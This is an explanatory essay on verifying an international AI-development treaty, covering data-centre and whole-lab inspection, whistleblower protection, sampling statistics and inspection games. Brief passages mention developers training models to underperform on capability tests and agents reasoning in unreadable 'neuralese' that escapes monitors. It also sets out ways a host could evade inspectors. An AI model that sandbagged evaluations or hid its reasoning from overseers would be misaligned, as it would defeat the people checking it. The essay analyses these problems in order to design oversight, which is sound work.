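It is much easier to confirm that a chip is off than to find out what it is computing. Scher and Thiergart suggest measuring a data centre's power use, checking its backup generators and perhaps looking at it with a thermal camera. If only some chips have to stop, inspectors can unplug those racks and leave the rest running. The most convincing proof is to take the chips out of the racks and stack them on a table. An unplugged chip can start again quickly, so inspectors might also lock away the power connectors. Switching off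 a whole data centre could do serious harm if it also runs a hospital's records or a bank's payments, which is a good reason to house AI chips separately.

The commentary on the MIRI draft compares continuous inspection with the US system for meat, in which federal inspectors work inside slaughterhouses and a plant may not slaughter animals for commercial sale without them. The comparison shows that a large industry can operate with permanent inspectors whose absence stops production. But meat inspectors have two advantages that inspectors at a data centre would lack. They work for their own government, so nobody suspects them of spying for a rival, and they can examine the product by looking at it.

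### Cost, sovereignty and lost computing

Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement would burden industry and financial markets. Idle chips would probably cost far more than inspectors. If a chip costs $30,000 and lasts five years, the example site would lose about $1.7 million a day while switched off. By comparison, the American agency planned to spend $82.9 million on all its INF inspections in 1988, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Teams Ready to Monitor Soviet INF Compliance*. That is roughly $230 million in today's money, which the idle site would lose in five months.

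Scher and colleagues reply that racing towards superintelligence is worse, because even a 10% chance of human extinction is unacceptable. This will persuade only governments that take the risk about as seriously as they do. A treaty that aimed only to slow development would need a cheaper way to deal with unverifiable chips than turning them off.

Scher and colleagues have a stronger answer on lost computing. Their draft leaves existing chips in place and lets people continue to use today's AI. Destroying the chips would be safer in one respect, because a country that expelled its inspectors could restart a large site within hours, whereas rebuilding a chip industry might take a decade or more. Scher and colleagues accept this danger because they believe good verification and a credible threat of enforcement would deter such a country. Resident inspectors would make the expulsion obvious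 on the day it happened, but they could not prevent the country from restarting the site.

Armed forces and intelligence agencies will object most to foreigners in their data centres. Under the notes to the book's draft treaty, the inspecting body could therefore use less intrusive methods at sensitive sites, as long as it could still establish that no dangerous AI work was going on there. However, according to the same notes, other countries may find such exceptions unfair. It is unclear which lighter methods would be good enough. Switching the chips off and letting inspectors watch the power supply from outside would reveal very little about a site's secret work, but few armed forces would agree to go without the computing.

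Scher and colleagues also respond to the objection that so much monitoring would help authoritarian governments. They propose narrow powers, transparency and control by several countries, and argue that uncontrolled superintelligence would concentrate power far more than the monitoring would.

### When something doesn't match

| Problem | How it shows | Possible innocent cause | What it might hide |
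|---|---|---|---|
| Unexplained repair | An open rack with no logged fault, or far more repairs than usual in one row | A cooling leak or a bad batch of chips | Swapped chips or new connections |
| Broken seal | A torn seal, or a pattern that differs from the photograph | Weak glue or a careless technician | Access to a rack or network tap |
| Inventory mismatch | A chip that is missing, unlisted or has the same number as another | A typing error | Removed, added or copied chips |
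| Camera gap | Missing or frozen pictures | A power cut | Work the host wants nobody to see |
| Excess power use | A row's meter reads higher than its chips should need | Hot weather or a faulty meter | Extra chips |
| Unlisted cable | A connection that is not on the signed plan | A temporary repair | A route around the taps or pod limits |
| "Broken" chip that works | A test before it leaves the site | An intermittent fault | Supplies for a hidden cluster |
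| Warm rack that should be off | A power meter or thermal camera | Fans or standby power | Undeclared computing |
| Delivery the host won't open | An argument at the gate | Trade secrets or safety rules | Undeclared chips |

Many of these warning signs will also appear at an honest site. If one seal in 200 broke by accident each month, inspectors would find about 14 broken seals on the racks every month. The example site would average about 97 chip replacements a week, and that number would often vary by ten or so by chance. Inspectors should therefore look for problems that coincide. A broken seal means little by itself, but much more if the camera above that rack failed on the same night and the row has used 5% more power ever since.

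## Placing inspectors inside AI laboratories

A treaty might limit automated AI research, in which AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) design and test better AI. It might also limit post-training, which is all the training a model gets after it first learns from a vast collection of text and other data. Inspectors at the gate can't check either limit, because they could account for every chip at the example data centre and still not know what its owner is teaching its models.

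Both kinds of work use the same chips, cables and power as work the treaty permits. An agent that improves a training method and an agent that repairs a bank's website are both models writing code. Post-training a model to refuse dangerous requests may differ from post-training one to break into computers only in the examples used and the answers rewarded. The evidence of which work is being done is in the laboratory's code and records, and in what its staff know.

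### What outsiders can see today

The European Commission has some of the strongest legal powers over AI developers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require access to the model, including its source code. It can also restrict a model's sale in Europe and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Act does not give officials a permanent place in a laboratory, and its powers work best when officials already know what to ask for. A developer could also argue that a model it uses only for its own research is not on the European market and so falls outside the rules.

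The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test models by agreement with the companies. *AViD Workshop 2026* notes that outside evaluators often have few resources and can see little of how developers make their models.

An employee of METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, described such work on the blog Planned Obsolescence. METR sent questionnaires to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta for a report on the risk that companies lose control of their AI. Every question needed an obvious link to that risk, so METR could not simply ask a company to describe its training process in detail. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, and the companies could black out anything before METR discussed the material more widely. For months only a handful of people at METR could talk about it. A friend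 of the employee compared this to checking a building's security by asking the owner about unlocked doors, without seeing the floor plan.

METR has also placed one tester inside a company for three weeks, but the tester could not even tell a manager how the work was going. In September Amodei proposed much wider access of this kind for outside evaluators, but no government yet gives a rival's officials similar access.

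### What whole-lab inspection would add

AI Frontiers proposes placing American inspectors in leading Chinese AI companies and Chinese inspectors in leading American ones. The inspectors could walk around the offices and data centres, question employees, and read the company's messages, code, work logs and chip-use records, but they could not change anything. AI Frontiers compares this access to that of a chief information security officer, who can look into almost every system a company has.

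Job logs show who used which chips and when, and the code shows what the job did. Messages may explain why someone wanted it, and chip-use records show whether the hardware was as busy as the logs indicate. AI Frontiers points out that AI companies already save all these records, and that most also record employees' screens and keystrokes, partly to produce training data. Setting up an inspection might therefore mostly involve giving inspectors read-only accounts.

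In practice, a company's messages also cover medical leave, legal advice and customers' complaints, which the host could reasonably want to keep private. But the host could hide other messages by claiming that they belong to one of these categories. The treaty could let a lawyer whom both sides accept read a random sample of the withheld messages and check that each belongs in the category the host has claimed.

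With this access, inspectors could enforce rules that they could not enforce from a data-centre gate. To limit automated research, they would identify the jobs using the most chips and find out whether any were meant to make AI more capable. They could check how long agents work without human supervision and how much computing the company uses for its own agents. They could also check that no agent starts a training run or releases a model by itself.

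AI Frontiers suggests testing a model's abilities before and after post-training. The treaty could allow training that makes a model safer, or better at a narrow task such as medical research, as long as its general abilities do not rise much. Inspectors would also look at the training data to see which skills it targets, because a developer could train a model to do badly on the tests.

### How nuclear and bank inspectors work

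AI Frontiers mentions that inspectors at nuclear plants and banks already question staff and look around for themselves. Their routines show what an ordinary day would be like for an inspector in an AI laboratory.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed inspectors at power plants since the late 1970s, usually at least two per site. They typically start the day in the control room, where they read the operators' overnight log and look for alarms and equipment that is out of service. They sit in on the managers' morning planning meeting and read new entries in the plant's problem-reporting system, where staff record anything from a leaking valve to a missed test. The inspectors then choose a few matters to follow up, perhaps by watching a pump test and checking it against the written procedure.

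Federal rules give these inspectors the same immediate access as regular employees, once they meet the plant's identification and safety requirements. The rules also forbid staff to warn one another that an inspector has arrived, unless the inspector asks them to. The inspectors do not operate the plant. If they see something wrong, they tell the shift manager, who has to deal with it.

Examiners from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a federal agency, work all year at the largest American banks. They read committee papers and the risk reports that managers write for each other, and they meet the people who run each business. They can't check every loan, so they take a sample and follow each sampled loan through the files, from the application to the latest repayment. They also judge how good the bank's own auditors are, to decide how far to rely on their work. The law lets examiners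 question bank officers under oath.

Inspectors in an AI laboratory could copy most of these practices. The problem-reporting system is especially worth copying, because daily reports of small faults are difficult to fabricate afterwards. But nuclear inspectors and bank examiners work for the government whose laws bind the plant or bank. A foreign inspector could not threaten a lying engineer with prosecution, so the treaty would have to require the host state to punish people who lie to inspectors.

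### A day spent tracing one job

Suppose a treaty requires laboratories to declare the purpose of every job above 10^23 operations. The example site performs about 10^20 operations a second, so it can complete at most 86 such jobs a day, few enough for a team of inspectors to look briefly at each one.

At half past eight, the inspectors' sorting software flags a job that ran for 31 hours on 84 racks, or 6,048 chips, and performed about 7 × 10^23 operations. It is logged as a test of a finished model. A test only has to read the model's weights, but this job saved a new two-terabyte file every two hours, as a training run would.

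The inspector first checks the size of the job. Power meters on those rows show that the racks were under heavy load for the same 31 hours, which matches the log. Next the inspector looks for the owner. An AI agent submitted the job from an engineer's account, and the log includes a fingerprint of the code. By ten o'clock the inspector has found the matching version in the company's code. It is a reinforcement learning program, so the description in the log is wrong.

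According to messages from the project, the aim was to help the model resist jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules. The treaty allows this. The inspector reads 200 randomly chosen tasks from the training data. All but three fit the explanation, and those three are ordinary programming exercises.

After lunch the inspector talks to the engineer, while a colleague talks to the engineer's manager in another room. The engineer and the manager both say the agent copied the description from an earlier job. The engineer adds that the programming exercises are there to keep the model from getting worse at other work.

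At three o'clock, the company runs the agreed tests on the old and new versions of the model while the inspector watches. Jailbreaks now succeed 3% of the time, down from 12%, and the programming score has hardly changed. The 15 files that the job saved are all still in storage, and the site's outgoing cable carried far too little data that week to have moved a copy. The inspector records that the job's description was false but had an innocent explanation, asks the company to correct the agent's template, and puts the agent's next few jobs on the list for review.

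To hide a forbidden run from this inspector, the host would have needed matching code, messages and data, two employees with the same story, and a model that did well on the tests. That is possible, but it takes planning and involves more people than falsifying a log entry. The inspector also needed to be able to choose each question based on the last answer. Cankaya's design lets only information that both sides have agreed on beforehand leave the site, which protects secrets much better but would not allow such a search.

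### Records that the host controls

The example's one serious weakness is that the host's own systems produced almost everything the inspector read. The power meters were the main exception.

In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost at least $6.2 billion on trades made by its London office, although about 65 federal examiners worked at the bank. A US Senate investigation found that the bank had omitted important figures about these trades from its regular reports, and that the examiners did not notice when some reports stopped coming. The examiners had wide powers, but they relied too much on summaries that the bank wrote for them.

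Inspectors should therefore read the original logs and keep a list of the records they expect, so that they notice if one is missing. The company's systems could also send them a digital fingerprint of each day's logs at midnight, which would reveal later changes but would not stop the company from entering false information in the first place.

Total chip-hours are harder to fake. The example site's 100,800 chips provide about 2.4 million chip-hours a day. If the logged jobs add up to 2.2 million, the company has to explain the other 200,000, and meters that the host does not control can show whether chips were idle for those hours. But this check would miss a forbidden job that the host disguises as a permitted one of the same size, so inspectors still need to examine what the jobs do.

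Messages are the easiest records to avoid, because engineers who want to hide something can talk in a corridor or use their own phones. Inspectors may notice if a project uses thousands of chips and nobody ever writes about it, but a host with capable AI could fabricate the missing conversations. *Verification for International AI Governance* makes the general point that a host can easily hand over a lot of information about its staff but can hardly prove that the information is complete.

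The inspectors would also see only the laboratories on the treaty's list. Military and intelligence agencies would be the least willing to be listed and the most able to keep a project secret. AI Frontiers argues that if a country refused inspection altogether, the other side could impose export controls or sabotage its training runs. That may frighten a government into cooperating, but it could also lead to the kind of conflict the treaty is supposed to prevent.

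### Keeping up with AI agents

Suppose a laboratory runs 10,000 research agents and each writes 100,000 words a day, including code and notes. Someone who reads for six hours a day gets through about 90,000 words, so reading everything would take more than 11,000 people. AI Frontiers therefore proposes that AI do the first reading. Inspectors could direct the company's own agents, or trusted outside agents, to look for possible violations and report them.

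The company's own AI agents have the most information about its systems, but the company could have trained them to overlook things. An outside agent avoids that risk but would need access to the same secrets. It seems sensible to use both and compare what they flag. If only the outside agent flags a certain type of job, the inspectors should ask why.

Software can't help if the agents' reasoning is not in words. Developers can read much of today's models' reasoning because the models work through problems in ordinary language. A model could instead reason in internal numbers that nobody can read, which researchers call neuralese. According to Planned Obsolescence, all four companies told METR that they did not use such designs. A treaty that relied on people reading agents' logs would have to prevent companies from adopting neuralese.

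The better solution is to slow the agents to a speed that people can follow. If an employee has to approve every job above 10^23 operations, inspectors have at most 86 approvals a day to check at the example site, however many agents work there. Limits on how long an agent may work alone would also require employees to review and sign for results at additional points.

Inspectors who look only at the biggest jobs would find out about new training methods late. A research team may try out a method on a few dozen chips before using it on thousands, and the discovery happens in the small experiment. Inspectors can catch some of these experiments by reviewing a random selection of small jobs, but they cannot stop researchers from thinking of new methods, which does not take much computing.

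### Does it matter if secrets leak?

Stealing AI secrets is slow and uncertain, and the thief may not know what is worth taking, so AI Frontiers is only partly right that states can steal them anyway. An inspector with a search tool could find the best training method, the experiments that led to it and the twenty approaches that failed. Knowing what failed saves a rival months of work. A company can also reduce the risk of theft by spending more on security, but a treaty right of access would rule out part of that protection.

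The country that is ahead would also lose more, because it has more to give away. At present that is the United States. American companies and some of the officials who designed the export controls on chips would probably oppose the plan for this reason.

Leaks could also weaken the treaty itself. If a method leaked from an inspected laboratory makes training three times as efficient, a hidden cluster of 14 racks can do what used to take 42. Chip limits would then have to be lower to give the same protection. This is a stronger objection than lost profits because it applies even to a government that cares only about safety.

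To protect the lab's secrets, inspectors could read the records on terminals that can't copy or send anything. They don't need access to the weights themselves, only to tests and fingerprints. Hackers would be tempted to target the inspectors' accounts, so those accounts should work only inside the building. Inspectors could still remember ideas they read, however, and most of the valuable ideas in AI are short enough to remember.

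A government should therefore accept whole-lab inspection only if it expects the leaks to do less harm than an unlimited race. That decision might be easy in a crisis, when AI Frontiers expects the political will to appear. In calmer times, governments might more readily accept a narrower version, such as one where inspectors see job logs and approvals every day but need a specific reason to open code or messages.

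### Plan A would publish the research

In Plan A, a scenario that the AI Futures Project recommends rather than predicts, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, who helped write it, named "total research transparency" as its second principle, after buying time, in an interview for Rodriguez and Cox. Such transparency would go much further than letting a few foreign inspectors read a laboratory's records.

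Roughly speaking, anyone could see what an AI company's researchers see and pay to run the same experiments. The main exceptions are model weights and customers' data. The weights would be hidden even from the researchers. In one version, all information leaving the research data centres would pass through a link of about one megabyte a second. At that speed, a trillion-parameter model's two terabytes of weights would take 23 days to copy out, even if nobody else used the link.

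Plan A still needs inspectors. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the two countries would move the chips they can trace, an estimated 98.5% of all chips, to licensed data centres called "whitesites". Each side could send auditors to the other's sites to check that the monitoring equipment is in place and that nobody has tampered with it. That equipment would take another year or two to develop. Once it worked, the public would do much of the reading that AI Frontiers leaves to inspectors.

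Planned Obsolescence makes a good case for letting everyone see AI research. Scientists do not yet know which training practices are dangerous, so it is difficult to write exact rules or list in advance what an inspector should look for. Outsiders who can see the research can notice problems nobody thought to ask about. A company that follows the wording of a rule while defeating its purpose would have to do so in front of competitors who understand the work and would be glad to report it. A company would also have less reason to hurry towards a better method if its rivals got it at the same time.

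The drawbacks are just as large. Under full transparency, companies would lose most of their valuable secrets, and the United States would lose much of its lead. The project guesses that about two-thirds of advances in AI methods would leak, though it calls this guess very rough. A company might also avoid studying its models' bad behaviour if it had to publish everything it found. The METR employee would like full transparency but expects something more limited, with outside auditors.

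In the comments on Plan A, one reader proposed almost the reverse. Chinese officials and researchers would always be present in American laboratories, and Americans in Chinese ones, but researchers would need security clearances, and sharing what they knew would be a crime. The aim would be to slow AI research by keeping ideas from spreading.

Another commenter replied that if someone then discovered a very efficient way to build superintelligence, both governments would know about it, and either could use it in a secret facility. The first commenter largely accepted this and said the main benefit was delay. The same objection applies to whole-lab inspection, since inspectors report to their governments. Publishing everything would make this danger worse, because many more people would have the method. Plan A's main answer is to limit the search for more efficient methods.

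Inspectors look like an easier first step than publishing research for two governments that distrust each other, because either side can withdraw inspectors if the arrangement fails, while publication can't be undone. The governments could still publish some material from the start, such as safety test results and the inspectors' general conclusions, so that outside scientists could question both.

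### Interviewing the staff

Employees may know things that a laboratory's records leave out. Baker and colleagues distinguish interviews, in which someone may accidentally reveal a violation, from whistleblowing, in which someone deliberately reports one.

Baker and colleagues would limit interviews to topics both sides have agreed on, so that inspectors can't use them to collect trade secrets. Inspectors can ask several people the same question separately and compare the answers. Small practical questions usually work better than accusations, because two engineers who have agreed to deny a secret training run may not have agreed on who fixed the cooling that weekend. Better lie detectors would make interviews more reliable, but Baker and colleagues do not recommend developing them, because governments could abuse them.

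Whom inspectors interview matters as much as what they ask. A researcher may know nothing about a hidden data centre that the company's purchasing department paid for. The table below uses the groups that Baker and colleagues list.

| Violation | People likely to know |
|---|---|
| A false declaration about a known job | Researchers and engineers on the job; managers and officials who ordered it; anyone who helped fool the monitoring devices |
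| A secret job at a declared site | The same groups, plus the people who run the chips |
| A hidden data centre | The same groups, plus builders, guards and maintenance workers; suppliers of chips and power; finance, purchasing and legal staff |

Some of these groups are small enough that an inspecting side could approach every member. Fooling the monitoring hardware would probably take specialists in hardware security. Academics whom Baker and colleagues interviewed estimated that there are 100 to 200 such specialists in the United States and at least 200 in Europe. The inspecting side could try to give most of the leading specialists a chance to report.

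### Protecting people who report violations

Baker and colleagues suggest face-to-face visits for whistleblowers, because an anonymous website is not enough when their government may have bugged their computers or put cameras in their homes. The inspecting side would secure a small office near the laboratory, and the host would have to send relevant employees there regularly. Every visit would last the same length of time, so nobody watching the door could tell who had reported something. Large companies such as the chip maker TSMC, which has around 100,000 employees, could send only the people most likely to know about a violation.

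Many employees would not recognise a violation, because they do not know what their employer has declared. The host could load its declarations onto a computer in a supervised room, where an employee would read the parts about their own work. A representative of each side would be present but unable to see the screen or keyboard. The inspectors would take only a fingerprint of the files, to confirm that they matched the declarations the host had made elsewhere. The employee could then tell the inspectors in private whether the declarations were true.

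The host might leave people off the list or send impostors. Inspectors can check names against published papers and social media, and find out whether visitors know what their jobs require. The people the host sends can also report that someone is missing.

Employees need a reason to take the risk of reporting violations. Baker and colleagues mention training, public support from political and industry leaders, asylum, and money. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices financial markets, pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the fines that result from their reports, and says it awarded about $600 million in 2023. Rewards also attract false accusations, so the inspecting side should pay only when it has independently confirmed a report.

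All this depends on the host's cooperation, and *Verification for International AI Governance* explains how a determined state could defeat it. The state could give the secret work only to loyal people outside the programme, and it could threaten the others or their families. It would not need to identify the whistleblower if employees believed that it could, or that it would punish everyone who might have talked. Inspectors would have trouble proving any of this, because a state has many private ways to put pressure on its own citizens.

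The report considers a scheme that reveals as little as possible. Each visitor would answer yes or no, and both sides would see only the combined result of many visits. This protects secrets and makes it harder to identify anyone, but inspectors would not know where to look if the result showed a single "yes" from 300 people. If honest visitors pressed the wrong button once in every 1,000 visits, 300 employees visiting four times a year each would produce about one false alarm a year.

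The chance that someone reports a violation depends heavily on how many people know about it. Suppose each of them has a 1% chance of reporting it. If 300 people know, there is a 95% chance that at least one will report it, but if the host confines the work to 20 people, the chance falls to 18%. If threats reduce each person's chance to 0.1%, the figures become 26% and 2%. These estimates are optimistic because they assume that people decide independently, when a single arrest could frighten them all into silence.

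*Verification for International AI Governance* concludes that such programmes can help in fairly open settings, such as academic research in open societies, but not with armed forces or secret government projects. Baker and colleagues are somewhat more hopeful, and add that interviews and whistleblowers can expose attempts to cheat the technical devices, since people have to carry out those attempts too. Commercial laboratories fall between the two settings. Their employees change jobs and talk to outsiders, but a government that took over a laboratory could stop both.

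A treaty would therefore probably get more from whistleblowers in the more open country, and inspectors from the less open country would have the easier job. The more open country's negotiators should know this when deciding how much the treaty may rely on whistleblowers.

Baker and colleagues suggest that, as AI agents replace researchers, a treaty could require developers to train the agents to refuse to help with violations and to try to report them. A host could remove this training, but it would need someone to do so, and that person could report the removal.

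## Planning spot checks

Ten pairs of inspectors need four weeks to check all 1,400 racks of the example data centre. Between full inspections they can check only a sample, which may suffice if it is random and large enough. They can calculate the sample size with simple statistics, but only after the two sides have decided what to look for.

### What to decide first

The smallest violation worth catching depends on the treaty's limit. Suppose the host has altered some chips so that they no longer record their work. With 1,008 altered chips, or 1% of the site, the host would need a little over three years to perform 10^26 operations but less than 12 days to perform 10^24. With 100 altered chips, it would need 32 years for 10^26 operations and 116 days for 10^24. Inspectors can therefore ignore 100 altered chips at one site if the limit is 10^26 operations, but not if it is 10^24.

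The sides also have to choose the unit they will sample, which can be a chip, a rack, a whole site or a record, such as the log entry for one repair. They need a complete list of those units to draw from.

Then they set the detection probability, which is the chance that inspectors following the plan will find a violation of the chosen size if there is one. The IAEA commonly plans for 20%, 50% or 90%, and calls these levels low, medium and high. The chance that a site with a clean result is honest also depends on how suspicious the site looked beforehand, so a 95% detection probability does not mean that the site is 95% likely to be honest.

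### How many chips to check

Let N be the number of chips at the site, r the number the host has altered, and n the number the inspectors check. Each altered chip has a chance of n/N of landing in the sample, and so a chance of 1 − n/N of escaping it. If each altered chip escaped or not independently of the others, all r of them would escape with probability (1 − n/N)^r. The inspecting side sets this equal to b, the chance it accepts of missing them all, and solves for n:

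n = N(1 − b^(1/r))

The IAEA uses the same formula and rounds the result up. The formula treats the altered chips as independent, which is not quite right, because each one in the sample leaves one fewer place for the others. As a result, inspectors who use the formula check slightly more chips than the exact calculation requires.

If 1,008 of 100,800 chips have been altered, inspectors need to check a random sample of 300 to keep the chance of missing them all to 5% (b^(1/r) = 0.99703, n = 300). If only 100 have been altered, they need to check 2,975 (b^(1/r) = 0.97049, n = 2,975).

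| Altered chips | Sample for 50% detection | For 90% | For 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,008 | 70 | 230 | 300 |
| 100 | 697 | 2,295 | 2,975 |
| 10 | 6,751 | 20,732 | 26,094 |
| 1 | 50,400 | 90,720 | 95,760 |

All these figures assume that an inspector who examines an altered chip recognises it.

The size of the site has little effect on how many chips inspectors need to check. If a site had ten times as many chips and the host had altered 1% of them, checking 300 would still be enough. But inspectors need a much larger sample if the host has altered only a handful, so sampling is a poor way to find them. Baker and colleagues warn that methods based on sampling and approximation may struggle to tell small violations from statistical noise. This is a particular problem for a treaty that limits research, because research needs relatively few chips, according to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier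 AI Research* (2026).

### Altered chips that share a rack

Three hundred randomly chosen chips would be spread over about 270 racks. Opening four whole racks, which hold 288 chips, would take less time. It would give about a 94% chance of finding an altered chip, assuming the host had scattered its altered chips evenly across the site.

But the host could put all 1,008 altered chips in 14 racks. The chance that four random racks include none of those 14 is 1386/1400 × 1385/1399 × 1384/1398 × 1383/1397, or about 96%, so the inspectors have about a 4% chance of finding an altered chip. Although they examine 288 chips, they make only four random choices, and once they have checked one chip in a rack, the other 71 add almost no information.

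Inspectors do much better by checking one chip in each of many racks. The unit is then the rack, with N = 1,400 and r = 14. The formula shows that inspectors need to check 270 racks for a 95% chance of detection. Checking the same 270 chips would give about a 93% chance if the host had scattered the altered ones. Since the host decides where the altered chips go, inspectors should use a plan that works for both arrangements.

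In the sample access schedule, four pairs of inspectors open 40 whole racks during a visit, which gives them a 33% chance of finding at least one of 14 altered racks. If a pair could check one chip per rack in 15 minutes, the same hours would cover 160 racks and raise the chance to 82%. But this would leave less time for tracing cables, so a team might examine a few racks fully and check one chip in each of the others.

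### When the test makes mistakes

The IAEA splits detection into two probabilities. Selection probability is the chance that the sample includes an item in violation, and identification probability is the chance that the test then identifies it. If a test identifies 80% of altered chips, the inspectors divide the sample size by 0.8, which raises a sample of 300 chips to 375.

This correction works only if the test misses altered chips at random. If the host has found an alteration the test never detects, inspectors could check all 100,800 chips and find nothing. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes checking for tampering as easy, but only if the chips already have good tamper-evident features.

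A partial answer is to use more than one test. In what the IAEA calls a nested plan, inspectors use a quick method on most of the sample and a precise one on a few items. They might read the serial numbers of 300 chips and send 20 of them to a laboratory. If the host has altered 1% of the site's chips, there is an 18% chance that those 20 include at least one altered chip.

Tests also raise false alarms. If a test wrongly flags 1% of unaltered chips, testing 300 of them will produce three false alarms on average, and at least one 95% of the time. An honest site would then fail as often as a perfect test would catch a site with 1,008 altered chips. The IAEA typically keeps the chance of a false alarm to around 1%. For a whole sample of 300 to meet that standard, the test could wrongly flag only about one unaltered chip in 30,000.

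Few tests are that good, so the inspectors should retest every flagged chip by a different method before they report it. If the second test confirms the problem, they can sample more chips to find out how widespread it is. The IAEA calls this a follow-up plan.

### Several visits and many sites

If each visit has a 30% chance of finding a violation, the chance that four visits all miss it is 0.7^4, or 24%, so the chance of finding it at least once is 76%. Nine visits would raise this to 96%. The calculation assumes that the inspectors draw a new sample each time and that the violation lasts through all the visits.

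How long inspectors have depends on what they are trying to prevent. *Timely inspection and deterrence*, a paper on the mathematics of inspection, uses the term "critical time" for the longest delay before detection that still meets an agreement's objectives. For 14 altered racks and a limit of 10^26 operations, the critical time is about three years. That allows twelve quarterly visits, each of which needs only a 22% chance of detecting the violation for the overall chance to reach 95%. With a limit of 10^24, the critical time is under 12 days, so quarterly visits would be almost useless and the treaty would have to rely on resident inspectors and instruments.

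Having to choose among sites further reduces inspectors' chances of catching a violation. Suppose a country has 100 listed sites and the treaty allows 20 visits a year, each to a randomly drawn site. Each site has an 18% chance of being visited in a given year. If the host has altered 14 racks at a single site, and inspectors have a 30% chance of finding them on a visit there, they have only about a 6% chance of catching the violation in a year and 16% in three years. If the host had instead altered 1% of the racks at every site, inspectors would almost certainly find some in 20 visits.

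It is better to allow inspectors to visit the same site more than once in a year. Ruling out repeat visits would raise the figure from 18% to 20%, but each site would then be safe from inspection for the rest of the year after its first visit.

A host with several sites can also lend chips between them, so that inspectors count the same chips twice. The IAEA calls this "borrowing" when it involves nuclear material, and guards against it by inspecting two or more facilities at the same time or within a short period. AI chips are easier to transport than nuclear fuel, so some data centre visits should also be paired in this way.

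### Drawing a sample neither side can rig

A spot check is worthless if the host chooses the racks, but if the inspecting side chooses them, the host may suspect it of picking the racks its spies want to see. The two sides can solve this by drawing the sample together.

To choose each rack, the host and the inspectors each secretly write down a number from 1 to 1,400 and seal it in an envelope. They open the envelopes together, add the two numbers, and subtract 1,400 if the total is higher. If the host wrote 412 and the inspectors wrote 1,133, the total is 1,545 and they open rack 145. As long as one side chose its number at random, every rack is equally likely, whatever the other side wrote.

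Digital fingerprints can replace the envelopes. Each side adds a long string of random characters to its number and publishes the fingerprint of the result before either side reveals its number. Without the random characters, the other side could compute the fingerprints of all 1,400 possible numbers and see which one matches. A side that dislikes the result might refuse to reveal its number, so the treaty should count a refusal by the host as a failed inspection.

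*Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, 2026) describes a more automated method, designed for auditing private data such as secret AI tests. The data's owner first registers a scrambled fingerprint of every item with several independent servers. A public network of computers releases an unpredictable number every few seconds, and a number released just after registration determines which items the owner must reveal. The draw is fair if at least one of the required servers is honest and any network operators who conspire are too few to control the network. Two rival governments that did not trust the network could add their own secret numbers to its output.

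The fingerprints would suit a host that doesn't want to hand over all its serial numbers, because it would reveal only those in the sample.

The method also has to stop a host from repeating the draw until it likes the result. Karamuk and colleagues give the example of a 10% sample from 1,000 items, ten of which are bad. A single draw has a 35% chance of missing all ten. If the host secretly makes five draws and shows only the most favorable, its chance of escaping detection rises to 88%. Karamuk and colleagues prevent this by having the two sides agree in advance on a name for each draw, and the servers accept only one list under that name. A host that abandons a draw after seeing the result fails the audit.

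No sampling method can select an item that is missing from the list. Karamuk and colleagues leave checking the list's completeness to other procedures. At a data centre, inspectors can partly check it by choosing random positions on the floor plan, including storerooms and repair benches, and seeing whether the chips they find there are on the list.

### Why notice time matters

A random sample loses much of its value if the host has time to prepare for it. Four pairs of inspectors who spend an hour on each rack need ten hours to examine 40 racks. Suppose they name all 40 when they arrive and the host can restore an altered rack in two hours. They will examine only eight racks before the host can restore the others, and the chance of finding at least one of 14 altered racks falls from 33% to about 8%. To avoid this, the inspectors can seal all 40 racks immediately, or open the envelope for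 the next rack only when a pair is ready to examine it.

Advance notice is harder to eliminate, because foreign inspectors have to travel and the host has to let them in. The inspectors therefore need evidence that the host can't alter before they arrive.

The IAEA faced a similar problem at plants that make nuclear reactor fuel. Material passes through these plants continually, so inspectors who come on fixed dates never see most of it. The IAEA dealt with this through short-notice random inspections, in which inspectors come on a randomly chosen date with little warning.

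The most useful part of the method comes before inspectors arrive, when the operator regularly submits declarations to a secure electronic "mailbox". These list what the plant has received, made and shipped, and the operator submits them without knowing whether an inspection will follow. *Field test of short-notice random inspections for inventory-change verification*, a report on a trial at a uranium fuel plant, explains that newly declared items should also stay at the plant for an agreed time. When inspectors arrive, they measure a sample of the items still there and compare the results with the declarations. Because the operator did not know which items would be checked, inspectors can draw some conclusions from the sample about all the items, including those that left between visits.

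The trial showed that the main parts of the method were practical at a large plant. Kumakura reports in *Modification of Short Notice Random Inspection approach for LEU fuel handling facility* that inspectors use it at Japanese fuel plants, where the number and timing of visits depend on how long each item stays. There has also been a proposal to extend it to plants that enrich uranium. The IAEA already has the right to enter the centrifuge halls of some of these plants at short notice, under rules that protect the technology inside.

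A data centre could use a mailbox too. Every evening the host would deposit fingerprints of its chip list, repair log and job log, and it would keep failed chips and the data needed for recomputation for an agreed time. If inspectors came on 12 random dates a year, an item kept for 30 days would have a 64% chance of still being there for at least one visit, and an item kept for 90 days would have a 97% chance. Longer storage can therefore replace some visits, and it makes a day's notice less harmful. As with a laboratory's nightly log fingerprints, inspectors would still need a tap or a meter to expose a false entry.

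### How much detection is enough to deter

Even a plan that would miss most violations can prevent them if the host thinks the risk of getting caught isn't worth taking. Mathematicians study this with inspection games, models in which an inspector decides how to check and the other player decides whether to cheat. The field grew out of work on arms control in the 1960s (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, *Inspection games*, 2002).

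Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, gives the basic result. Let G be what the host gains if it cheats and gets away with it, P what it loses if the inspectors catch it, and p the chance that they do. Complying gains and loses nothing. The host does better by complying if pP is greater than (1 − p)G, which means

p > G / (G + P)

If the gain and the penalty are equal, inspectors need better than a 50% chance of detection. If the penalty is three times the gain, 25% is enough. If the gain is 20 times the penalty, they need 95%. The inspecting side can therefore make up for a small sample with a larger penalty, provided the host believes the inspecting side will impose it. The formula also helps divide visits among sites. Sites where the host could gain more from cheating need more visits, but every site should have some chance of a visit.

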